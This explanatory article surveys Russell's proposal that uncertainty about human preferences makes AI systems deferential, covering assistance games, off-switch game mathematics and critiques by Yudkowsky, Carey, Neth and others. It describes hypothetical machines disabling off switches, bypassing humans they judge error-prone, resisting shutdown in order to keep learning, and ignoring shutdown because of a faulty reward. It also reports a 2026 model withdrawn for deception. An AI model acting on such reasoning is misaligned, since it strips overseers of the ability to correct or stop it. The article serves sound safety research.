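# Russell's principle of humility: uncertainty about human preferences as a basis for AI safety

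## What Russell proposed and why

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to keep people in control of machines that make better decisions than they do. He argued that designers should build machines whose only purpose is to serve human preferences, and leave those machines uncertain about what the preferences are. Such a machine has something to gain from asking permission, accepting correction and letting people switch it off, because people have information about their preferences that it lacks.

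Russell uses "preferences" in a technical sense, to mean how a person would rank complete possible futures, including gambles between them. The ranking covers health, family, politics and everything else the person cares about, and nobody could write it all down. Economists and AI researchers represent such a ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person.

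### The standard model and the off switch

Russell begins by criticizing his own field's standard model, his term for the approach most AI systems follow, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. A route planner receives a destination and a travel time for each road, then searches for the fastest route. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the model to the old idea that people act intelligently when their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. This idea is reasonable for people, who have every right to pursue their own objectives. But a machine's objectives come from its designers, who leave things out when they write them down.

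King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a similar example from a textbook Russell co-wrote. If a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

Someone can easily fix a vacuum robot by switching it off and rewriting its reward. Russell worries about machines capable enough to anticipate that fix. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, and it can predict that somebody may switch it off on the way. Because it ranks plans only by the chance that the coffee arrives, a plan that first disables the switch scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that leaves the switch working, so the robot disables the switch. Russell (2019) summarizes this in *Provably Beneficial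 AI*, a set of lecture slides, as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot needs no survival instinct to act this way, but its model of the world must include the switch and some action that affects it, which an ordinary route planner's does not. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell extends the reasoning to acquiring resources and to blocking anyone who might interfere.

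Russell allows that the standard model works if the objective is complete and correct or if people can easily reset the machine, two conditions that AI and Faith quotes in a review of the book. He expects both conditions to fail as machines become more powerful.

### The three principles

*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The machine has no goals of its own, not even staying in working order. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a separate law of self-preservation. Russell thinks such a law is unnecessary, because a machine that serves people will keep itself running to the extent that this benefits them.

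The second principle is the one about humility: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are."

The third principle is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Russell defines behaviour broadly to include choices, failures to act, commands, requests, permissions, and even the objects people make and the institutions they live under.

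Russell wrote his principles for designers, unlike Asimov's laws, which were rules built into the robots for them to obey. The designer gives the machine a range of possible human utility functions, with a probability for each. If Russell is right, the machine's ordinary calculation of what to do next will then lead it to behave humbly, without an explicit rule telling it to.

The second principle makes a robot safer only when combined with the other two. Without the first, a robot could have its own objective, such as getting coffee, and be unsure what its owner prefers. Her preferences would matter to it only as facts that help predict whether she will get in the way. Uncertainty about them gives the robot a reason to be careful only if satisfying them is its whole task, as the first principle requires. With the first principle but not the third, nothing people do would carry information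 about what they prefer. The robot would learn nothing by asking or waiting, so it might as well act on its best guess.

### Why researchers ignored uncertainty about objectives

In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and they adopted probability theory to handle this uncertainty. But they still assumed that the machine knew its objective perfectly. This assumption does no harm in chess, where the rules define winning. Russell points out in his essay that it fits badly with a program that recommends medical treatments, because the patient, relatives, doctors and insurer all have preferences that the program does not know at the outset. He says he does not know why the field missed this for so long. Part of the explanation may be that uncertainty about objectives is irrelevant in standard decision problems,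 a mathematical point Russell (2017) made in earlier slides.

In an example adapted from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine can produce 90 paperclips, 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 staples. A paperclip is worth t dollars to its owner and a staple 1 − t, where t is between 0 and 1. The machine is not told t. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible preferences before it sees any evidence. Here every value of t is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Ninety paperclips are worth 90t, which averages $45, and ninety staples also average $45. The mixed batch is worth 50t + 50(1 − t) = $50 whatever t is. The machine therefore makes the mixed batch, just as it would if its designer had told it that t was exactly 0.5.

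The same thing happens in general. If the value U of an action a depends on unknown preferences θ, the machine ranks its actions by the average E[U(a, θ)]. That average is itself a fixed objective, so the problem no longer involves uncertainty and reduces to the standard model.

The equivalence no longer holds if the machine can learn about human preferences before it acts. If it finds that t is 0.9, it should make 90 paperclips, worth $81; if it finds that t is 0.1, it should make 90 staples. No single value of t fixed in advance would produce both choices. A machine that must act at once can achieve at most max E[U(a, θ)], the best average utility available from a single action. A machine that first sees some evidence e can choose the best action for that evidence. Its average utility over all possible e is never lower, and it is higher whenever some possible e would make the original choice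 inferior. For Russell, the main difference between the old model and the new one is that preference information flows from people to machines while the machines are running.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, turned this idea into a formal model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Russell now calls these models assistance games.

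An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine, who share the human's payoff. The initial state of the world and a parameter θ describing the human's preferences are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. The human sees θ, but the machine does not. At each step, both players observe the state, choose an action and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and the state then changes. An optimal pair of strategies gives the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted if the modeller chooses.

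The machine learns what the human wants so that it can help her, without acquiring her tastes. It may learn from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, and it should then bring them some rather than start wanting coffee itself. The human knows that the machine is watching. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats her as an expert who acts as if alone, but in an assistance game she may do something slightly worse for herself now because the machine can learn more from it.

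The paperclip example becomes an assistance game once the machine's owner moves first. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine sees what she makes, then makes its own large batch, and the game ends.

Suppose to begin with that she ignores the machine. Her options are worth 2t, 1 and 2(1 − t), so she makes two paperclips when t is above 0.5, two staples when it is below, and has reason to make one of each only at exactly 0.5. A machine that expects this will answer two paperclips with 90 paperclips, two staples with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. But now she has a reason to change what she does, because her choice also determines the machine's:

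| Her choice | The machine's reply | Total worth to her | Total if t = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92t | $45.08 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | $51.00 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) | $46.92 |

At t = 0.49 she likes staples slightly more. Making two staples would earn her $1.02 immediately, against $1.00 for one of each, but the machine would then make 90 staples, when she would much prefer the mixed batch. By making one of each, she gives up two cents immediately but ends up $4.08 ahead.

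Making one of each is her best choice when 51 is at least as large as both 92t and 92(1 − t), which means t is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). When she makes one of each, the machine learns that t is in this range. The machine cannot do better by changing its replies either. After one of each, its average for t is 0.5, so the mixed batch is best. After two paperclips, the average is about 0.78, so 90 paperclips are worth about $70, compared with $50 for the mixed batch. By the same reasoning, 90 staples are best after two staples.

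On average over all values of t, she ends up with $51.50 if the machine cannot see her move, $69.00 if it watches while she ignores it, and about $69.27 if she teaches it. If the machine knew t from the beginning, she would get about $69.28. So in this example, most of the benefit comes from the machine learning from her move, and her teaching adds nearly all of the rest.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a larger role for teaching in a simulated navigation task, where a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot behaved better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after demonstrations that aimed only for the highest reward. However, the demonstrator was an algorithm programmed with the way the robot would interpret its movements.

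The owner in the example knows t exactly and never makes mistakes, but real people's preferences are harder to infer from their behaviour. Russell points out that a machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer from a chess player's losing move that the player wanted to lose. He also raises the problems of people whose preferences change over time, machines that might mould preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and acting for many people who disagree. He treats these as open research problems, and the third principle depends on solving them well enough that behaviour remains informative.

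### The behaviour Russell expects

Russell uses assistance games to predict how a humble machine would act. It would ask questions and seek permission, because an answer that could change its best action is worth having. His slides apply this to image recognition. Designers have usually trained classifiers as if all mistakes were equally bad, although labelling a photograph of a person as a gorilla is far worse than most errors. A classifier uncertain how bad each mistake would be would label the safe cases, answer "don't know" on others and ask people for guidance.

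A machine that is uncertain about human preferences also acts cautiously. Russell uses the example of fetching coffee to show that it can still act. A request for coffee is evidence that, other things being equal, the person values coffee more than the machine had supposed. The machine doesn't need to know the value of everything else in the house if it leaves everything else as it was. Russell argues that leaving things alone is usually a good policy because people have already been arranging the world to suit themselves, so its present state reflects their preferences. He calls the resulting behaviour "minimally invasive".

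A robot that is uncertain about human preferences also accepts correction. In this literature, deference means leaving a decision to the human when the machine could act alone, and corrigibility means accepting shutdown and modification. Russell's 2019 slides include a theorem that an uncertain robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. In his 2022 essay, he calls the incentive "nonnegative", which allows it to be zero. The mathematics of the off-switch game specifies when it is positive and when it is zero. Russell also writes in the essay that a robot that solves an assistance game will not leave people worse off than they would be without it, under certain assumptions about its prior, including which preferences the prior treats as possible.

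Russell has since applied the proposal to AI assistants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues offer assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training assistants on people's ratings of their answers. They argue that this method creates incentives for deception, and acknowledge that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings.

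### "Alignment" in October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told the technology news site The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a longer account of the interview. Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to think that the only solution was a machine perfectly aligned with them, one that knew exactly what they wanted, which he called an unattainable goal. He also rejected the idea that alignment is a one-off process after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

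The remarks fit the second principle closely, although the headline sounds like a retreat. Under the standard model, an objective that nobody can specify perfectly is likely to lead to disaster, because the machine will pursue whatever people managed to write down. Russell's alternative assumes that the machine does not know what people want, and it relies on evidence and correction that continue for as long as the machine runs.

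The book's principle requires only that the machine be uncertain "initially", but the remarks imply that it will always have some uncertainty, because it can never know exactly what people want. That may not be enough to keep it deferring to them. If no further evidence could reduce the remaining uncertainty, the machine acts on an average over the possibilities, as the paperclip machine did when it could not watch its owner. Russell's critics build on this when they object that learning ends deference.

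## What the mathematics of the off switch shows

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off rests on a small assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, set out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that when Russell talked to other AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI, the possibility of just turning a machine off kept coming up. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues wanted to express the coffee robot's reason for disabling its switch in very simple mathematics, and to find when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

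### The game

A machine is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U. The machine does not, but it has a probability for each value U might take. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U. This covers any way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can wait, which means telling her what it proposes and letting her decide. If she allows the action, the result is U. If she switches the machine off, the result is 0.

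As in any assistance game, both players receive the human's payoff. The machine chooses whether she can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the model needs an option without oversight because its purpose is to measure a machine's incentive to take that option.

Let p(U) be the chance that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[p(U)U] on average. Without her, the machine can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching off, whichever is larger. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

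Δ = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the human is rational, so she allows the action when its value to her, U, is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. If the action is good, waiting for her decision yields as much as acting at once, and more than switching off. If the action is bad, waiting yields 0, the same as switching off, while acting at once yields a loss. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting has a higher expected value than both alternatives, even when the probability that the action is good is 99%.

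The result depends on her choice carrying information about U. If lightning tripped the switch with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], and the machine could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. In earlier work on the shutdown problem, Nate Soares and colleagues adjusted a machine's utility function without modelling a human who might know better than the machine. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best outcome of that approach was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

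A machine that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her. If it knows that the action is worth u > 0, acting yields u and waiting yields p(u)u, so Δ = −(1 − p(u))u. If u is negative, switching off yields 0 and waiting yields p(u)u, so Δ = p(u)u. If she never makes mistakes, p(u) is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, so Δ is zero in both cases and the machine is indifferent about waiting. If there is any chance that she will choose wrongly, Δ is negative, and the machine acts without waiting for her when u is positive and switches itself off when u is negative. So with a rational human, Δ is positive while the machine has real doubt about whether to act, and zero once it has none.

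### Booking a hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the game with an assistant deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance she will say yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of arising and are worth −20 on average. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) works through the same numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*.

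Now suppose she gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate ε, however much is at stake. She turns down some good bookings and approves some bad ones, so asking is worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε. This stays above 10 until ε reaches 8/26, about 31%. The assistant should therefore keep asking even if she is wrong 30% of the time, because it knows so little about her preferences.

A more confident assistant tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it believes U lies between −5 and +25, booking at once is still worth 10, but she can prevent only small and unlikely losses. The last row of the table is an example from Neth.

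| Range of U, all values equally likely | Booking at once | Asking, if she never errs | Error rate above which it should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −5 to +25 | 10 | about 10.4 | about 4% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

In each row, the limit is the expected loss from bad bookings divided by the sum of that loss and the expected gain from good ones. For the hotel in Russell's example, it is 8/(18 + 8). As the assistant becomes surer that the booking is good, the limit approaches zero, so no error rate above zero is low enough to guarantee that every uncertain machine will defer.

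*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about U and lets the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. Waiting is better than acting if the losses the human prevents by stopping bad actions exceed the gains she forfeits by blocking good ones. If most of the expected value lies in good bookings, an owner who often blocks them weakens the case for asking more than one who sometimes lets a bad booking through.

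### When mistakes depend on the stakes

People are less likely to make a mistake when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the formula p(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows her decisions come closer to coin tosses. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

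Δ = σ²E[p′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here p′(U) is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The term with σ² is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly her decisions respond to U. The other term is the loss from being overruled by someone who decides at random.

For example, suppose the machine's belief about an action's value has mean 10 and standard deviation 20. Acting at once is worth 10, while waiting is worth about 14.0 if the human is perfectly rational. At β = 10, she approves an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 50 more than 99% of the time, and waiting is worth about 12.1. At β = 40, her approval rates for those actions fall to 56% and 78%. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, less than acting at once, so the machine acts without her.

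People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with the car's driving.

But the same calculation could lead a machine to override a competent adult it had mistaken for a poor judge. Filan called it "calculated deference" when a machine weighs an order to stop against its own estimate of what is best. He worried that the machine might be wrong about what people want, or about how their actions relate to their preferences, and that some of its mistakes could not be undone. Hadfield-Menell answered that calculated deference works well if designers have identified the features of the world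 that matter to the decision. If they have not, he would want the machine to defer as a general policy, at least for a long initial period.

Hadfield-Menell's and Wängberg's models also assume that every action has a single value to her, even if she misjudges it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who cannot compare their options, either because their reasoning is limited or they have several utility functions in mind. Such a person's yes or no may not reflect a settled preference.

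### The cost of too much uncertainty

Since uncertainty strengthens a machine's incentive to wait, a designer might want to make the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a version of the game where a designer builds a machine for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and the machine receives a noisy estimate of its own customer's preferences. The designer can program the machine to treat that estimate as less reliable than it is, which keeps the machine more uncertain and strengthens its incentive to wait.

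The customer did best when the machine's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that point further strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but made the outcome worse for the customer, especially when the machine had more actions to choose from. A person with an off switch can reject a bad proposal, but the machine still has to find a good one. A hotel assistant that disregards most of what its owner has told it will ask before booking, but it will also suggest many hotels she doesn't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident machines will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

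### When the machine knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. This is a large assumption, since the machines that worry Russell would probably have more information than their supervisors. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, dropped it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that a machine may do best by bypassing a perfectly rational human, even when both want the same outcome.

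In their File Deletion Game, a woman asks a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine writes code that works on only one of them, and only the machine knows which: legacy code works on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

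| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks the human before running its code. Running version 1.0 would give her an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5, so she refuses. Running version 2.0 would give her an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 5, so she agrees. Her average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

When the machine has written legacy code, she gives the wrong answer both times, refusing it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allowing it on version 2.0, where it fails. The machine does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best any pair of strategies can achieve. If the machine could tell her which code it had written, it could always ask, and she would get an average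 of 2.

Garber and colleagues found cases where a machine defers less when the human is better informed, though one might expect it to defer more. In a variant of the game, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to ask every time. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1.

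Once she can see the full number, she also agrees when the version is 1.1. Agreeing then gains 3 if the code is type B but loses 2 if it is type A. Her extra information makes her answers about type A code worse, so the machine now runs that code without asking and consults her only about type B. Her average payoff rises to 4/3, although she has less control.

Garber and colleagues also prove that giving a machine less information, or a limited way to share its information with the human, can make it defer less. The machine can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and it never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information that it lacks.

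In these examples, the machine bypasses the human only when this improves her average payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown for this reason could still harm her, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what she cares about. Their proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in practice.

### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

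The original game lasts one round, and the machine loses nothing by asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed both assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. Their game has 100 rounds, and the machine can take either of two actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to switch off. From this it learns that the action was bad, but it learns nothing about the other action. Switching off would give up 99 rounds in which the other action might be useful, so the machine stays on, takes no action that round, and proposes the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "off", so that "off" can be reserved for cases where the machine has nothing worthwhile left to do.

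Over many rounds, the machine may also propose long plans, which are harder for the human to judge than single actions. The more likely she is to make mistakes, the more reason the machine has to disregard her. It could ask her to approve one small step at a time, but then she would have to answer far more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug or touches a couch cushion, and they call such a robot practically useless.

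If answering a question inconveniences the owner, the machine should ask only when the answer is worth more than the inconvenience. If the hotel's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60, asking a perfectly rational owner is worth 8 more than booking at once. If the range is −5 to +25, asking is worth only about 0.4 more, so even a small inconvenience would lead the assistant to book without asking her.

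Freedman and Gleave still found these failures somewhat reassuring. Their machines usually paused or fell back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to go ahead with something the human had just rejected. They suggest that corrigibility may "fail gracefully", and call for research into whether anyone can put a limit on the remaining danger.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines a penalty for asking with private information on both sides, and also penalizes the human for overseeing the machine. In one case, a machine that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks selectively. The human cannot tell good proposals from bad, so she either lets them all through or shuts them all down, and still incurs the penalty for the extra questions.

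A machine may also defer for reasons other than uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a machine that chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses whether to oversee it. The machine's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the machine down.

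### Wanting information and accepting a decision

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the principle behind the paperclip example, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for decision-makers that maximize expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that real machines may not meet these conditions. Designers might want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a machine will sometimes refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a machine that accounts for its own possible updating errors can have good reason to refuse free information.

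This objection matters most if the machine receives the human's answer and then decides for itself what to do. If the human's decision takes effect automatically and she never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so even a machine that judges options by their worst case has no reason to avoid waiting.

Neth's other objection is that a machine that does value information may be willing to listen to its owner but not to let her decide. In the hotel example, where the booking is worth between −10 and +90, there might be a 2% chance that the owner's answer misrepresents her preferences because she misspoke or is deceiving herself. Asking and obeying is then worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Asking and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel even if she said no. After hearing "no",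 it would still estimate that the booking is worth nearly 3 to her on average.

One of the paper's referees suggested that a machine in this position should not defer. Neth accepts that the machine is acting rationally given its beliefs, and that others may find this acceptable if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game appealed to people worried about AI because it seemed to secure deference without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly. If people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and Neth expects a good prior to be as hard to specify as human preferences.

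## Whether deference lasts once the machine has learned

In the off-switch game, a machine's incentive to wait for the human shrinks as it becomes more certain of her preferences. Yet Russell wants the machine to learn those preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this learning will eventually end the machine's deference, and that a machine able to foresee this may resist shutdown long before then. His objection is called "the problem of fully updated deference", where a fully updated machine is one that has learned everything about human preferences that it expects to be able to learn.

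### Why learning can beat shutdown

*Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, where Yudkowsky published much of his work on alignment, starts with the case for deference. To illustrate, suppose a machine has two theories of what people prefer and considers them equally likely. No plan does well under both, and the best compromise scores 50 whichever is true. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue their real preferences with their own limited abilities and score 60. A machine that knew the right theory would score 100.

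| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Acts now on the compromise | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves people to it | 60 |
| Stays on, learns which theory is right, then acts | 100 minus the cost of learning |

If the machine had only the first two options, it would shut down willingly, even though, if it knew what people wanted, it could serve them far better than they can serve themselves. Yudkowsky objects that it also has the third option, staying on to learn. This beats shutting down unless the learning lowers the payoff by more than 40.

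The machine can prefer to stay on even if it learns imperfectly. If acting on the wrong theory scores 0 and the evidence picks out the right one 90% of the time, staying on is worth 90 before any deduction for learning. The machine then prefers to stay on if the deduction is less than 30. The evidence has to be right more than 60% of the time, or shutdown does at least as well even with no deduction.

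The machine can work all this out before it has learned anything. If learning reduces the value of staying on by 10, staying on is already worth 90 to it, so a shutdown today would lose 30. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown while it is still unsure which theory is right. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be no more corrigible than if its designers had fixed its objective as whatever it will believe after all its learning.

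Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their paper on the off-switch game. In their model, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about her preferences. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. They also point out that a machine with perfect knowledge of her preferences could still need an off switch, because she might know something about the world that it doesn't.

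Giving the machine uncertainty that it cannot resolve would probably not preserve deference. The machine let people shut it down only because it expected them to do well under whichever theory was true. If people behave differently under the two theories, the machine can learn by watching them. If they would behave the same way under both and still score 60, then some plan scores 60 under both, and a capable machine could probably find one at least as good. If human behaviour has no connection to the right theory, the machine has no reason to leave the decision to people, and will act like the paperclip machine that could not watch its owner.

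Yudkowsky would like a machine to treat an attempted shutdown as a sign that its own reasoning will go wrong, even after it has taken that sign into account. This is difficult because a machine that revises its beliefs on new evidence normally expects the revised beliefs to be more reliable. Arbital leaves this as an open problem.

### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in October 2022, in comments that the blogger Scott Alexander published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Alexander had illustrated the problem with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. The machine has a reason to ask about the colour, but no reason to let people stop it from making paperclips.

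Russell answered that a machine could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its prior had given every other objective a probability of zero. He wants the machine to start with a weak prior that spreads probability over many possible preferences. It should then converge gradually and act cautiously while it can still learn more.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop deferring without becoming certain. It stops learning when it no longer expects to find evidence worth looking for, and it then maximizes the average value across the remaining possibilities. Because it can predict this, it will defend itself beforehand.

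Russell also argued that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action like any other in the off-switch game. If observing uses scarce resources or blocks train tracks, people might object, so the machine has a reason to ask first. It can skip asking only if observing is certain to be harmless, in which case Russell sees no problem.

This is a good answer to the numerical example as it stands. If learning lowers the payoff by 10, people who understand the situation will let the machine continue, because they will get 90 instead of 60, and the machine loses nothing by asking them. They would refuse if they expected it to reach the wrong conclusion. But if the machine's prior excludes their real preferences, none of its theories can explain the refusal correctly. It may decide that they have made a mistake, and in the off-switch game a confident machine has a reason to bypass people who make mistakes.

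Russell's third argument allows for a prior that excludes the truth but includes something close to it. If maximizing the machine's approximation of human preferences gave people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky doubted anyone could get that close. He said any learning rule people now know how to state would end up so far from human values that maximizing the result would destroy everything people care about.

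Much depends on how closeness to human preferences is measured, and Russell measures it by how well people fare once the machine has acted. A utility function could match human preferences on 999 outcomes out of 1,000 but give its highest score to the remaining one, which people would hate. The function would look nearly right in most comparisons, but a machine that used it and could bring about any of the outcomes would choose the one people would hate.

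They also disagreed about how much it helps to have a machine learn preferences that nobody can write down. Alexander had suggested that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone must still write the rule for learning. Russell compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but he said the machine would not let anyone fix a mistake in the rule.

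The last disagreement was about whether anyone could build such a machine. Alexander had written that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems play assistance games, and Russell replied that this was true only of systems based on deep learning. Yudkowsky granted that researchers can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined environments such as board games, but said they do not know how to make one pursue actual paperclips rather than a webcam image of paperclips.

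Alexander declined to say which side was right. He thought the answer depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

### Mistakes that evidence does not correct

Carey's MIRI-supported paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how this could happen. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the machine what to do.

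In 10% of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It takes the risky action regardless of what the human tells it or what it learns about θ. In half of these cases the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so she would do better if she never switched the machine on.

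An off switch does not help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty machine expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the switch. If the programmers force it to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty machine can find a way to reach its goal that avoids the switch.

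Carey tried two ways of removing the incentive to avoid it:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down when its reward function is correct too, so it is useless.
- A reward equal to what the machine would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the switch costs it something. If avoiding the switch brings even a slight gain, perhaps because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch.

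The theorems about deference do not cover this machine, because they assume that its beliefs about human preferences follow correctly from the evidence. Carey argues that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble as the wrong sign. Testing may not reveal the fault. Suppose a machine cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. After watching the human take the good action, it predicts her behaviour perfectly but takes the bad action itself.

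Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss, so the example shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be. The example makes a strong case against relying on the machine's uncertainty as the only safeguard, since people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that has code people can verify and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

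A machine can be impossible to correct even when its prior includes the truth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block must go at the side for the lower shape, but it can go at the side or on top for the taller one. The robot assumes that the person ignores it and that she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal.

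If she wants the lower shape, she places a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wants the lower shape is twice as likely to make this move as someone who wants the taller one. If it began with a 30% probability that she wants the lower shape, it raises that to 46%, so it still completes the taller one, and no move available to her would have stopped it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by changing how the robot interprets her moves. If it assumes that she chooses them partly to inform it, it can infer from a block placed at the side that she wants the lower shape, because she would have built upwards to signal the taller one. The robot then follows her lead whatever it first believed. Their proof covers a limited class of games in which a single move can reveal the person's goal.
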